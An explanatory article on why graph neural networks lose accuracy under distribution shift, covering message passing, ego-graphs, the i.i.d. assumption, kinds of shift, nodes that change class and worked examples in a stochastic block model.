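# Distribution shift in graph data: why graph neural networks lose accuracy on new nodes, and why random test splits hide it

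## What does a graph neural network predict, and what does "independent data" mean for its nodes?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as papers that cite one another or accounts that send each other money. It predicts a property of each member, or node, from its own attributes and those of the members around it. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Models of every kind lose accuracy because of it. Networks add a complication because the standard theory of model testing assumes independent examples, and the members of a network are connected.

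A graph is a set of nodes and the links (or edges) between pairs of them. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), a collection of public datasets for testing GNNs, includes a graph of 169,343 computer-science papers from the preprint server arXiv and the 1,166,243 citations among them. Each paper is a node and each citation is a link. A node's features are the recorded facts about it, here 128 numbers that summarise the words in the paper's title and abstract. Its label is the paper's subject, one of 40 areas such as machine learning or operating systems, which authors and moderators assign by hand. The task is to predict the subject of papers whose labels are missing.

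A node's degree (d) is its number of neighbours. The average degree in this graph is 13.7, ignoring citation direction. Homophily (h) is the share of links that join nodes of the same class. It tends to be high in citation networks because papers mostly cite work in their own field. In *GraphLand*, Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova (2024) count all the popular citation benchmarks as homophilous. In the 2020 experiments, a plain neural network that used only the 128 numbers classified 55.5% of the test papers correctly, while a simple GNN that also used the citations classified 71.7% correctly.

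### One layer of message passing, by hand

In each layer of a GNN, every node combines its current description with those of its neighbours, a process called message passing. In an invented example, paper P has three neighbours, A, B and C, and each paper's features are reduced to two counts, the number of machine-learning words and the number of operating-systems words in its abstract.

| Paper | Machine-learning words | Operating-systems words |
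|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 |
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| Mean of all four | 3 | 1 |

The layer first averages the four rows, which gives (3, 1). It then multiplies the average by a table of weights. Training would normally set these weights, but suppose they make the score for machine learning the first number minus the second, and the score for operating systems the second minus the first. The result is (2, −2). The layer then replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves (2, 0), so it classifies P as machine learning. Without its neighbours, P would have scored (0, 2) and been classified as operating systems. Whether the neighbours corrected an error or caused one depends on whether papers like P cite within their own subject.

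Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, give the general rule. Write zₖ(v) for the description of node v after layer k, with z₀(v) equal to its features. Then

mₖ(v) = AGGREGATE of zₖ₋₁(u) over all neighbours u of v

zₖ(v) = σ( Wₖ · [zₖ₋₁(v), mₖ(v)] )

AGGREGATE can be a mean, a maximum or something more elaborate. The square brackets join the node's own description and the neighbours' summary end to end, Wₖ is the table of weights for that layer (the same for every node), and σ is a simple non-linear step such as setting negatives to zero. The example of P pools the node with its neighbours instead of keeping them separate, a variant that Hamilton and colleagues also describe. It is close to the graph convolutional network (GCN), the simple GNN that produced the 71.7% above. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*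 (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the GCN, which differs from the example in one way that matters for shift. It scales the message from u to v by 1/√((dᵤ+1)(dᵥ+1)). If A had 99 neighbours, its message to P would have a weight of 1/20, compared with 1/4 in the plain average. Because these weights depend on degree, a change in degrees changes the output even when the features stay the same.

### Why the real input is the ego-graph

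After one layer, P's description depends on A, B and C. A's description now includes a summary of A's own neighbours, so a second layer brings those into P's description too. Each layer reaches one step further, so an L-layer GNN bases its prediction for a node on the node's ego-graph, which consists of the node and all nodes within L steps of it, with their features and links. Leskovec (2023) teaches in the Stanford course *Machine Learning with Graphs* that two papers with identical ego-graphs must receive identical descriptions, even if they differ in ways that the graph leaves out.

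Ego-graphs grow quickly with each step. If a paper has 14 neighbours and each of those has 13 others, its two-step ego-graph contains up to 1 + 14 + 182 = 197 papers. Going much deeper gains little, at least on the data available in 2017, when Hamilton and colleagues found that a second layer improved results by around 10 to 15% on average, while further layers added 0 to 5% and multiplied the running time by ten to a hundred.

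### What a held-out test set estimates

Training means choosing the weights. The ordinary method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses those that make the average error on the training nodes as small as possible:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ( f(Gᵥ), yᵥ )

Here Gᵥ is the ego-graph of training node v, yᵥ its true subject, f the GNN, n the number of training nodes and ℓ a penalty for a wrong or low-confidence prediction. This average makes the trained model look more accurate than it is, because training fitted the weights to these same nodes. Researchers therefore set some labelled data aside before training and measure the error on that.

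This is justified by the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each example is a separate draw from one fixed distribution. Under this assumption, the University of Edinburgh's *Generalization* slides state, a given model's expected test error equals its error over the whole distribution, so the test set gives an unbiased estimate of performance on future examples. The *Generalization* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning explains that this works for test data but not for training data because the model is fixed before it is evaluated on the test sample, which leaves only a mean to estimate. With 10,000 independent test papers and a true accuracy of 72%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points.

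All of this depends on the assumption of independence. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a teaching page from the French computer-science laboratory LORIA, states that independence "serves as a warranty". That warranty no longer holds if the test sample depends on the training sample.

### How linked nodes break the assumption

Node classification "completely breaks this i.i.d. assumption", William Hamilton writes in the textbook chapter *Introduction*. It does so in two ways.

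The inputs overlap. P belongs to its own ego-graph and to those of A, B and C. In a two-layer GNN, a paper with the degrees assumed above sits in as many as 197 ego-graphs, so editing its abstract can change 197 inputs. The ego-graphs of any two papers within four steps of each other share at least one node, and one of those papers can be in the training set while the other is in the test set.

The labels of linked nodes are also correlated. If the 40 subjects were equally common, two papers picked at random would share a subject 2.5% of the time, but in a graph with h = 0.6, two papers joined by a random link share a subject 60% of the time. Knowing one paper's subject therefore helps predict the subjects of the papers linked to it. GNNs use this correlation to make predictions, so nobody would want to remove it from the data.

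How much harm this does depends on which papers are dependent. Correlation among the test papers alone makes the accuracy estimate noisier but doesn't change its expected value. If errors come in groups of 20 papers with a correlation of 0.1 inside each group, 10,000 test papers give about as much information as 3,400 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.45 to nearly 0.8 percentage points. Dependence between training and test papers is more serious because it can change the expected accuracy, and a random split of the graph creates a lot of this dependence.

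Researchers mostly use an approximation. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, split the single large graph into ego-graphs, each paired with one label, and treat the labels as independent given the ego-graphs. This assumption would fail if, for instance, two linked papers came from the same workshop and one moderator labelled both, but the features didn't show this. *Structural Alignment Improves Graph Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), which relies on a similar "bag" of independent ego-graphs, acknowledges that real graphs do not fully satisfy the assumption. It argues that correlation fades with distance and that a node's immediate surroundings hold most of the useful signal. That is a reasonable argument for using the approximation to describe shifts, but it gives no reason to trust error bars that treat the nodes as independent, since the strongest correlations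 are between the closest nodes.

### Settings, splits and tests

A node classifier can be tested in two settings, which differ in what data is available during training. In the transductive setting, the graph includes the test nodes with their features and links, and only their labels are hidden. Kipf and Welling used this setting on Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven subjects. They trained on the feature vectors of every paper but only 140 labels, 20 per subject. In the inductive setting, the test nodes and their links are absent from the graph during training. Hamilton and colleagues trained on biology papers from 2000 to 2004 and then classified papers from 2005. The transductive setting suits moderators who retrain their model after a batch of new papers arrives, while the inductive setting applies to those who train once and keep using the same model.

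In either setting, the nodes can be divided into training and test sets by a random split or by a temporal split, which is based on the date each node appeared. For the arXiv graph, *Open Graph Benchmark* prescribes a temporal split, with training on papers up to 2017, tuning on those from 2018 and testing on those from 2019 onwards. Not every combination of split and setting resembles real use. Bazhenov and colleagues observe that inductive tests in the literature typically pick the unseen nodes at random, whereas in practice nodes are unseen because the graph has grown.

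An in-distribution (ID) test uses nodes from the same source as the training nodes, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses nodes from a shifted source. The random split of the arXiv graph gives an ID test, and the temporal split gives an OOD test. The GCN scored 73.5% on the ID test and 71.7% on the OOD test.

### Kinds of shift

The environment is the context, usually unrecorded, that shapes how nodes, links and labels come about: the year, the preprint server, the moderators' habits. Wu and colleagues write its influence as a product. For a graph G, labels Y and environment e,

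P(G, Y | e) = P(G | e) · P(Y | G, e)

The first factor describes which inputs occur, and the second which labels go with them. A new environment can alter either.

Covariate shift is a change in only the first factor. Suppose the share of abstracts about neural networks doubles between 2017 and 2019, but a paper with given words and citations would still have the same subject. The model then receives many inputs of a kind that was rare in training, but the rule it was supposed to learn remains correct.

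Under concept shift, the second factor changes. The moderators might decide to file papers on machine translation under language instead of machine learning, and the same ego-graph would then have a different label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes this as a change in the definitions of the labels. No one can predict such a change from the old labels alone.

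Structural shift is a change in the pattern of links, for example in degree, density or homophily. It can take the form of either of the other two kinds of shift, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) list a structural form of each in *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts*. If reference lists grow longer, only the inputs change, and the shift is covariate. But suppose operating-systems papers begin to cite many machine-learning papers. Homophily falls, and the neighbourhood that marked P as a machine-learning paper now fits an operating-systems paper just as well. The relation from ego-graph to subject has changed, although nobody has redefined a subject. Real shifts rarely occur one at a time, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* that features and links may change together.

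ERM doesn't protect against any of this, because it minimises error only on the training distribution. Wu and colleagues show how it fails in a small linear model of a citation network. A paper's venue helps to determine its subject in every environment. Its citation index depends partly on the subject and partly on the environment, which makes it a spurious feature, an input that goes with the label in training but not everywhere. A one-layer GCN may put weight on both. The weights that work in every environment are 1 for venue and 0 for citation index. Even with data from many environments, ERM gives them weights of (1 + s²)/(2 + s²) and 1/(2 + s²), where s measures how much the environment disturbs the citation index. With s = 1, these are two thirds and one third. As s approaches zero, both approach one half, so ERM relies most on the citation index when the training environments disturb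 it least. On papers from the same mixture of environments as the training data, ERM's weights have the lowest possible average error, so they would score better than the stable weights on an ID test.

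## How do shifts arise when nodes are generated together?

In the example of venue and citation index, an environment disturbed every paper at once. Wu and colleagues, who devised that example in 2022, also describe how this can happen. In their account, an environment e first produces a whole graph, with all its features and links:

G ~ p(G | e)

Each node v then gets a label that depends on its ego-graph and on the environment:

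yᵥ ~ p(y | Gᵥ, e)

The sign ~ means "is a random draw from". If e is computer science up to 2017, the first step draws all the abstracts and citations from that period at once. In the second step, a moderator looks at each paper and its surroundings, one paper at a time, and assigns it a subject. Covariate shift changes the first step, and concept shift changes the second.

The arXiv graph has many labels, but it is a single draw from p(G | e). When reference lists grow longer, thousands of overlapping ego-graphs change together. Wu and colleagues remark that one can skip the first step in practice because there is usually only one graph. This simplifies the training average, but even a very large graph may provide a sample of only one environment.

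They seek a model that minimises average error in the worst environment that could occur. Training data never cover all environments, so the task is hopeless unless something stays the same across them. They assume that each ego-graph contains a summary r that is enough to predict the label up to noise, and that p(y | r, e) = p(y | r), so r relates to the label in the same way in every environment. In the example, r is the average venue score of a paper and its neighbours.

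### When the ego-graph leaves something out

The second step rests on the assumption that labels are independent given the ego-graphs. Wu and colleagues justify it by treating the ego-graph as a Markov blanket, meaning that the rest of the graph adds nothing about the node's label. The probability of all the labels is then a product:

p(Y | G, e) = Π p(yᵥ | Gᵥ, e)

The product can fail for reasons other than an unrecorded workshop shared by two papers. If a moderator copies a paper's subject from its main reference, one label depends directly on another, and the ego-graph misses this because it contains features and links but no labels. Something more than L steps away may also influence a label. Finally, the product holds only for a known e, so an unrecorded environment can leave labels correlated.

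In *Residual Correlation in Graph Neural Network Regression*, Jia and Benson (2020) found large failures of this kind. In one of their graphs, the nodes are US counties, links join counties that share a border, and the features are demographics such as median household income. The task was to predict each county's margin of victory in the 2016 presidential election from 30% of the results. An ordinary GNN's errors were correlated between neighbouring counties, which should not happen if the ego-graph contains all the relevant information. A correction that passed the known errors on to nearby counties raised R², the share of variance explained, from 0.45 to 0.63. With this correction, even a plain neural network that ignored the neighbours' features beat a standard GNN in most of the experiments.

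Such correlations can persist from one period to another. Jia and Benson fitted a model to county unemployment rates using 60% of the 2012 labels, then gave it 10% of the 2016 labels. It reached an R² of 0.65 on the other counties in 2016, compared with 0.53 for a GNN trained on 60% of the 2016 labels. *A Unifying Generative Model for Graph Learning Algorithms* (2021) lists independent predictions among the major shortcomings of GNNs because they ignore such correlations.

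More recently, *CGRL* (2026) has criticised the use of the ego-graph as a unit. It traces the idea of a stable part of the input to the classification of whole graphs, where the cause of a label often sits in one compact piece. It argues that an ego-graph is often too coarse a substitute when the nodes of a single graph affect one another through overlapping neighbourhoods. That seems fair, but the two-step model is still useful for identifying where a change enters.

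### One graph and no record of its environments

To learn which relations hold across environments, a training method would ideally have data from several environments, with each example labeled with its environment. Wu, Nie and colleagues (2024) point out in *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* that image datasets often record the context of each picture, but graph datasets seldom record the context of each node. Wu and colleagues (2022) treat a single training graph as a single environment, and add that even when several graphs are available, there may be fewer than five.

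*Dissecting the Failure of Invariant Learning on Graphs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead models a single training graph as a mixture of nodes from several environments. The arXiv data can be read either way. They include each paper's year, so each year could be treated as an environment. But the year doesn't identify which moderator handled a paper or which conference it was written for, and papers cite work from other years, so the yearly groups are not separate draws.

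Without variation, lasting and temporary relations look the same in the data. Suppose that papers on operating systems happen to have long reference lists during the training period. The data fit the rule "long lists mark operating-systems papers" equally well whether it holds everywhere or only in those years, and more papers from the same years would not show which is true. Outside knowledge might, such as knowing that a leading conference had just lifted its page limit.

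### The environment as a common cause

Wu, Nie and colleagues model the environment as a common cause of the ego-graph and the label. In their example, a GNN predicts whether users of a social network like playing basketball. Users whose friends love sports tend to like it on any network. On a network formed at a university, having young friends is also correlated with liking basketball, because both are common there. That correlation may not hold on LinkedIn, where ages and hobbies vary much more, and a GNN that relied on it would then make mistakes.

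Pooling users from two networks can create a correlation that exists in neither. In this invented example, 90% of users at the university have mostly young friends and 60% like basketball, while on LinkedIn both figures are 20%. Within each network, friends' age is unrelated to liking basketball. But in a pool with equal numbers of users from each, 53% of those with young friends like basketball, compared with 24% of the rest. The whole difference arises because users with young friends are probably from the university. If a model trained on the pool is then used only on LinkedIn users, it will give those with young friends a 53% chance of liking basketball, when the true figure is 20%.

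Training on the university alone would not produce this correlation, because a constant cause cannot make two other things vary together. The model would learn that 60% of users like basketball whatever their friends' age, and that rate would be wrong on LinkedIn. Friends' age would matter within one university only if the relation were specific to that university, for example because young friends bring a user into a campus league. The factor P(Y | G, E) allows for this case.

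The environment also affects the model's output by shaping the training data, which determine the weights and therefore every later prediction. Wu, Nie and colleagues use this diagram to justify a training method that estimates the hidden environments.

Researchers disagree about how much of the input is unaffected by the environment. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) assumes that a change of environment affects only parts of the data-generating process at a time. *Towards OOD Generalization in Dynamic Graphs via Causal Invariant Learning* (2026) lets the environment influence the factor that causes the label, and lets their relation change over time. If that is right, even a model that uses only true causes will face changes in their distribution.

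### The two-feature example, worked and corrected

In the example of Wu and colleagues (2022), the label is a number. It equals the average venue score x¹ over the paper's neighbourhood Nᵥ, which includes the paper itself, plus noise. The citation index x² equals the average label over the same neighbourhood, plus noise, plus an offset ε that the environment sets:

yᵥ = mean of x¹ᵤ over Nᵥ + n¹ᵥ

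x²ᵥ = mean of yᵤ over Nᵥ + n²ᵥ + ε

Each paper has independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The offset is the same for all papers in an environment, as when a citation database widens its coverage and every count goes up. Across environments, the offset has mean 0 and variance s². The GNN predicts θ₁ times the average venue score plus θ₂ times the average citation index. In this notation, the published weights for ERM are θ₁ = (1 + s²)/(2 + s²) and θ₂ = 1/(2 + s²).

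It is odd that the degree does not appear in these formulas, because the offset should stand out more when a paper has more neighbours. Averaging ten independent noise terms gives a variance of 1/10, but averaging ten copies of the same offset gives the offset itself, with its variance still s².

The appendix proof explains the omission. There, the averaged citation index is given as the averaged venue score plus the paper's own two noise terms plus ε, but it should contain the average noise of all the neighbours. With a shared offset, the two expressions agree only if the neighbourhood is a single paper. The prediction error in this proof has the same form as in the "non-graph version" of the model that Wang and colleagues analyse, which has no links.

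The correct answer is easy to find for a group of d + 1 papers that all link to one another. Write a for the group's average venue score and n̄¹ and n̄² for its average noise. The prediction error for paper v is

(θ₁ + θ₂ − 1)·a + θ₂·(n̄¹ + n̄² + ε) − n¹ᵥ

The first term vanishes if the weights add up to 1. The expected square of the rest is

1 − 2θ₂/(d + 1) + θ₂²·(2/(d + 1) + s²)

which is smallest at θ₂ = 1/(2 + (d + 1)·s²). Setting d = 0 gives back the published formula.

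| Variance of the offset, s² | Published weights (venue, citation index) | Weights in a linked group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.92, 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.99, 0.01 |

So when the training data cover many environments, the published formula overstates how much ERM relies on the citation index in a well-connected group. The top row, which applies to a single training graph, is the same in both versions. With only one environment, the offset is a constant that any model with a constant term absorbs, and nothing in the data shows that the citation index is unreliable.

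In the group of ten, those equal weights give an expected squared error of 0.95 on papers from the training environment, while the stable weights (1 for venue, 0 for citation index) give 1.00. If the offset rises by 3, every prediction of the ERM model is too high by 1.5 and its error goes up to 3.20, while the error of the stable weights stays at 1.00. A larger neighbourhood makes this trade worse, because the gain in the training environment, 1/(2(d + 1)), shrinks as the degree d grows, but the loss after a shift remains a quarter of the squared change in the offset.

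All this depends on neighbours sharing the disturbance. Wang and colleagues, who extend the example to GNNs of any depth, draw a separate disturbance for each node. In a fully linked group, these disturbances average out as fast as the noise does, and the best θ₂ is 1/(2 + s²) at every degree. Neighbours probably share real disturbances only in part, since Wang and colleagues observed that spurious features tend to vary more within small areas of a graph than stable ones do.

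### What real causes change

Whatever its cause, a shift changes the distribution of ego-graphs that a GNN receives, as *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) notes, or the labels that go with them. The common causes differ in which parts of the data they alter.

| Cause | Features | Links | Class shares | Relation of ego-graph to label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | New topics and words | Longer reference lists | Fields grow or shrink | Moderators redefine subjects |
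| Place | Local products, local language | Denser in mature markets | Differ by country | Laws and definitions differ |
| Network growth | Only through new nodes | Old nodes gain links | Can change, as when new classes appear | Changes if new links follow other habits |
| Selective labelling | Labelled nodes are untypical | Labelled nodes are untypical | Can be far off | Distorted if labelling depends on the label |
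| A known node changes class | May change with it | Often lag behind | Nearly constant if moves balance | Old surroundings, new label |

The two-step model does not represent class shares separately. In *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2024) reverse the order, generating labels first and then features and links from the labels. The class shares, the features given the class, and the links given the class can then each change alone. Both models can describe the same data, but a change to one part of one model may require changes to several parts of the other. Suppose the share of machine-learning papers rises from 50% to 80%. A paper that looks equally typical of machine learning and the other subject used to have a 50% chance of being machine learning, and now has an 80% chance. In the two-step model, this change in class shares alters both the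 inputs and their relation to the labels.

Location can affect all the nodes in a graph at once. Liu and colleagues split a large citation network by country, with American papers in one graph and German papers in another, and found that the two graphs had different linking patterns. *Matcha* (2024) gives the example of a network that links shoppers who buy the same products, where shoppers in mature business regions may have more links. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists want to separate the particles produced by the main proton collision from those produced by other collisions around it. Liu and colleagues show that when the number of other collisions changes, two particles with the same mix of neighbours can have different origins.

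Features and links also change together. *Graphs Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives each environment one hidden factor for features and another for links. In *CATeye* (2026), a study of people who abuse shopping vouchers, the features also help determine the links, so a new region or period affects the links both directly and through the customers' attributes. Correcting the features and links separately would miss the indirect effect.

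The relation between ego-graph and label can change even when the relation between a node's own features and its label does not. Tai, Zou and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Node-Level Graph Domain Adaptation by Alleviating Local Dependency*, offer a proof that this requires dependence among the features of different nodes. They argue that if the features were independent, the neighbours would add no information about the label. But that step also assumes that the neighbours' features are unrelated to the node's label. For example, suppose papers come in linked pairs, and each paper's only feature is a random 0 or 1. In one graph the label records whether the two numbers match, and in the other whether they differ. All the features are independent and a paper's own number predicts nothing in either graph, yet the relation between ego-graph and label is reversed. Such changes can therefore come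 from dependent features or from labels that depend directly on neighbours.

As a graph gains nodes, the ego-graphs of its old nodes change. A paper from 2015 keeps the same abstract, but its ego-graph grows as later papers cite it. *GOTHAM* (2025) studies a class's prototype, a representative description of its members, in a graph that keeps all its links while new nodes attach to old ones. Under these assumptions, the expected distortion of the model's output rises strictly over time. However, a prototype can move without reducing accuracy if the prototypes of different classes stay far apart.

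Selective labelling can cause a shift without changing the graph. Liu and colleagues mention financial networks in which differences in national law and in collection periods confine the fraud labels to certain regions. If the choice of which accounts to label depends only on their ego-graphs, the labelled accounts are untypical, but the relation between ego-graph and fraud stays the same. If the choice depends on the label itself, that relation is distorted in the labelled data. Suppose 10% of the accounts with a certain ego-graph are fraudulent, and investigators label half of the fraudulent ones but only 5% of the honest ones. Fraud then makes up 53% of the labelled accounts with that ego-graph, and a model trained on them will learn a rate about five times the true one.

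### Known nodes that change class

So far each node's label has been fixed, but labels can change over time as researchers switch fields or listeners develop new tastes. In *Chasing Label Shifters*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) call a node a shifter if its class has changed since the previous snapshot of the graph. They built three datasets to study such nodes.

| Dataset | Nodes | Links | Label | Snapshots | Average share of shifters |
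|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBLP-S | 34,717 researchers | Joint papers | Main research area (2 classes) | 14, yearly | 2.62% |
| GossipCop | 6,091 social-media users | Reading the same article | Whether most articles read were fake | 37, weekly | 4.06% |
| Music | 878 listeners | Hearing the same track | Main genre (5 classes) | 24, monthly | 18.77% |

All seven of the tested GNNs, which were designed for changing graphs, were less accurate on shifters than on stable nodes, by up to 50 percentage points. On the music data, up to 76% of the errors on shifters predicted the listener's old genre, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong genres.

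Kim and colleagues attribute this to the neighbours. When a researcher changes fields, most co-authors are still in the old one, and message passing keeps the researcher's description close to theirs. Homophily distinguished the shifters the models got wrong from those they got right. The misclassified shifters had fewer neighbours in their new class than the correctly classified ones and, before the change, had had more in their old class. Changes in a node's own features or in its neighbours' features helped to identify shifters but hardly distinguished these two groups. Accuracy was 3% among shifters whose descriptions still lay closest to the old class and 94% among those whose descriptions had clearly moved to the new one.

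Kim and colleagues distinguish this problem from distribution shift, and the two-step model supports their view. If 2.62% of researchers change fields in the same way every year, the distribution of ego-graphs and labels can stay constant even though individuals move. A shifter is then a node whose label is an unlikely draw from p(y | Gᵥ, e), because its ego-graph is typical of one class and its label belongs to another. Searching for relations that hold in every environment does not address this, and the method Wu and colleagues proposed in 2022 did little better on shifters than a plain GCN.

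Giving the classifier a signal that a node might have changed class did help. Kim and colleagues' add-on, CHASE, estimates the probability that a node has just changed class and passes this estimate to the classifier, along with the node's own unaveraged features and the model's previous prediction. In training, it also pulls the descriptions of shifters towards their new class. CHASE raised accuracy on shifters in all 21 combinations of model and dataset. For a GNN that feeds graph convolutions into a recurrent network, accuracy on shifters in the researcher data rose from 63.9% to 82.3%, while accuracy on stable researchers fell from 97.0% to 96.3%.

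Kim and colleagues report that readers of real news were twice as likely to turn to fake news if they had a neighbour who had recently done so than if they had one who had long read it, and they conclude that recent shifters are more influential. This conclusion calls for some caution, because two users in the news dataset are neighbours if they read the same article, and the articles they read also determine their labels. One popular fake story could link two users and push both over the 50% line in the same period without either having influenced the other. A user can also become a shifter because of a single article, by reading two real stories and one fake one this week and the reverse next week.

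## How can a node's prediction fail when its own features have not changed?

Kim and colleagues studied nodes that had changed class while their neighbours lagged behind. A GNN's prediction can also fail when a node keeps its features and class but its neighbourhood changes. We can calculate the size of this effect in a simple random-graph model. The model also lets us separate this effect from a different problem, which is that some neighbourhoods carry little information in any period.

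### The contextual stochastic block model

The contextual stochastic block model draws links from a block model and, separately, features from a mixture of Gaussian distributions (bell curves), one for each class. *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification* (2021) used this model to study when averaging over neighbours helps a classifier, including on data unlike the training data.

In the two-class version, each node has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a feature

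x = y·r + noise

where the noise has mean 0 and variance σ². Real nodes have many features, but here only the component along the line between the two class averages helps to tell the classes apart, so one number is enough. Two nodes of the same class link with probability p and two nodes of different classes with probability q, which makes the homophily h = p/(p + q). In a graph of 10,000 nodes with p = 0.0018 and q = 0.0002, a typical node has nine neighbours from its own class and one from the other, so h = 0.9.

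Now take a GNN layer that averages the features of a node's d neighbours and predicts +1 if the average is positive. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives the distribution of this average as a step towards a theory of GNNs' confidence. For a node of class +1, each neighbour contributes +r with probability h and −r with probability 1 − h, plus its own noise. The expected contribution is hr − (1 − h)r = (2h − 1)r. Its variance has two parts: r² − (2h − 1)²r² = 4h(1 − h)r² from the neighbour's uncertain class, and σ² from the noise. Averaging d independent contributions leaves the mean alone and divides the variance by d:

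signal = (2h − 1)·r

variance = (4h(1 − h)·r² + σ²)/d

If the average roughly follows a bell curve, it has the correct sign with probability

accuracy ≈ Φ(signal/√variance)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

### Same features, different accuracy

When r = σ = 1, a classifier that uses only the node's own feature is correct with probability Φ(1) = 84.1%, whatever happens to the links. The accuracy of a classifier that uses the neighbour average depends heavily on the links.

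| Homophily h | Neighbours d | Signal | Variance | Accuracy by the formula | Exact accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.136 | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.196 | 67.4% | 67.6% |
| 0.3 | 10 | −0.4 | 0.184 | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.680 | 83.4% | 83.7% |

With ten neighbours at h = 0.9, averaging removes most of the noise and cuts the error rate from 16% to under 2%. At h = 0.6, the same rule does worse than ignoring the graph. At h = 0.3, it is wrong more than 80% of the time, because most neighbours belong to the other class and pull the average toward it. The nodes' own features have the same distribution in every row.

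The last column avoids the bell-curve approximation by adding up the cases of 0, 1, 2 and so on neighbours from the node's own class. The formula is close throughout, but it is rougher at very low degree and at very high accuracy, where a small absolute error matters more. With a single neighbour at h = 0.9, it gives 75.4% instead of the exact 77.3%. In the top row, it gives an error rate of 1.5% instead of 1.8%, which underestimates the error rate by about a sixth. Bahi also notes that the approximation improves with degree and reports that his formulas hold to within a few percent at about 20 neighbours.

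A GCN also includes the node itself in the average, which helps a little. Bahi's formula for this case puts the three accuracies with ten neighbours at 99.1%, 74.6% and 24.8%. The signal vanishes at h = (1 − 1/d)/2, or 0.45 with ten neighbours, instead of at 0.5. The node's own features can tip the average when its neighbours are almost evenly split, but they can't outweigh seven neighbours from the other class.

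### Shifted nodes and harder nodes

Accuracy can fall on new nodes because the model's learned weights are wrong for them or because they carry less information about their labels. Retraining the model on a large labeled sample of the new nodes distinguishes the two causes. The accuracy that retraining recovers was lost to shift, and the rest of the drop is due to the new nodes being harder for this kind of model.

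The next table shows this for two models, both first trained at h = 0.9 with ten neighbours. One uses only the neighbour average. The other weights the node's own feature and the neighbour average separately, like the GNN of Hamilton and colleagues. All figures come from the bell-curve formula.

| Test nodes | Average only, old weights | Average only, retrained | Own feature and average, old weights | Own feature and average, retrained |
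|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.9, d = 10 | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| h = 0.6, d = 10 | 67.4% | 67.4% | 78.2% | 86.4% |
| h = 0.3, d = 10 | 17.6% | 82.4% | 30.9% | 91.4% |
| h = 0.9, d = 2 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 87.5% | 91.8% |

At h = 0.3, retraining the average-only model reverses the sign of its weight, because a node now usually differs from its neighbours. Accuracy rises from 18% to 82%, so shift caused most of the drop. The remaining 16 points are lost because the task is harder. A neighbourhood with a 70:30 mix is weaker evidence of a node's class than one with a 90:10 mix.

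Nodes with two neighbours are inherently harder to predict. The average-only model already has the right sign for them, and no new weight can make up for the eight neighbours they lack. A benchmark that tests on nodes of unusual degree will partly measure this difficulty, even if it reports the whole loss as an effect of shift.

How much of a loss counts as shift also depends on what the model can relearn. At h = 0.6, retraining does not improve the average-only model, but it raises the two-part model's accuracy by eight points because that model learns to rely more on the node's own feature. Retraining also recovers about four of the 12 points that the two-part model loses on nodes with two neighbours. No method can exceed the Bayes-optimal accuracy, which *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) defines as the highest that any algorithm could reach if it knew the parameters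 of the block model. This limit is unknown for real graphs, and a retrained model may fall short of it, so in practice one compares the old model with a retrained one and treats the gain as a lower bound on the effect of shift.

### How changed features spread

A node's prediction can also fail because other nodes' features change, even if the links stay the same. Suppose the features of a random 5% of nodes change. A node with ten neighbours then has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of having at least one changed neighbour. With two layers, a typical arXiv paper's ego-graph contains 197 papers, as calculated earlier, so it almost certainly includes a changed node.

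More nodes are affected when the changed nodes are highly connected than when they are chosen at random. If the changed 5% of nodes account for 20% of all link ends, the share of ten-neighbour nodes with at least one changed neighbour rises to 89%.

A changed neighbour does not always cause an error, and its effect is smaller when the node has more neighbours. In a plain average over d neighbours, a change of Δ in one neighbour's feature moves the result by Δ/d. Suppose a node of class +1 has h = 0.9, and one neighbour's feature falls by 2, the distance between the class averages. With ten neighbours, the average drops by 0.2 and the chance of a correct prediction falls from 98.5% to 94.8%. With two neighbours, the average drops by 1 and the chance falls from 83% to 40%.

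This dilution happens only when the changes are few or unrelated. Two changes that affect every node show the difference, again with r = σ = 1, h = 0.9 and ten neighbours.

| Change to every node's feature | Own feature only | Neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 98.5% |
| Noise doubles, independently for each node | 69.1% | 88.7% |
| The same offset of +1 for all | 73.9% | 64.7% |

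Independent noise cancels in the average, so the graph still helps a lot. A common offset, as in the citation-index example, does not cancel. Averaging shrinks the ordinary noise, which makes the offset larger relative to it, and the graph model ends up less accurate than the model without a graph. An intermediate case is when the changed nodes mostly link to one another, for example because they all come from one new research area. Fewer nodes outside the group then have a changed neighbour, but nodes inside it receive almost the whole change.

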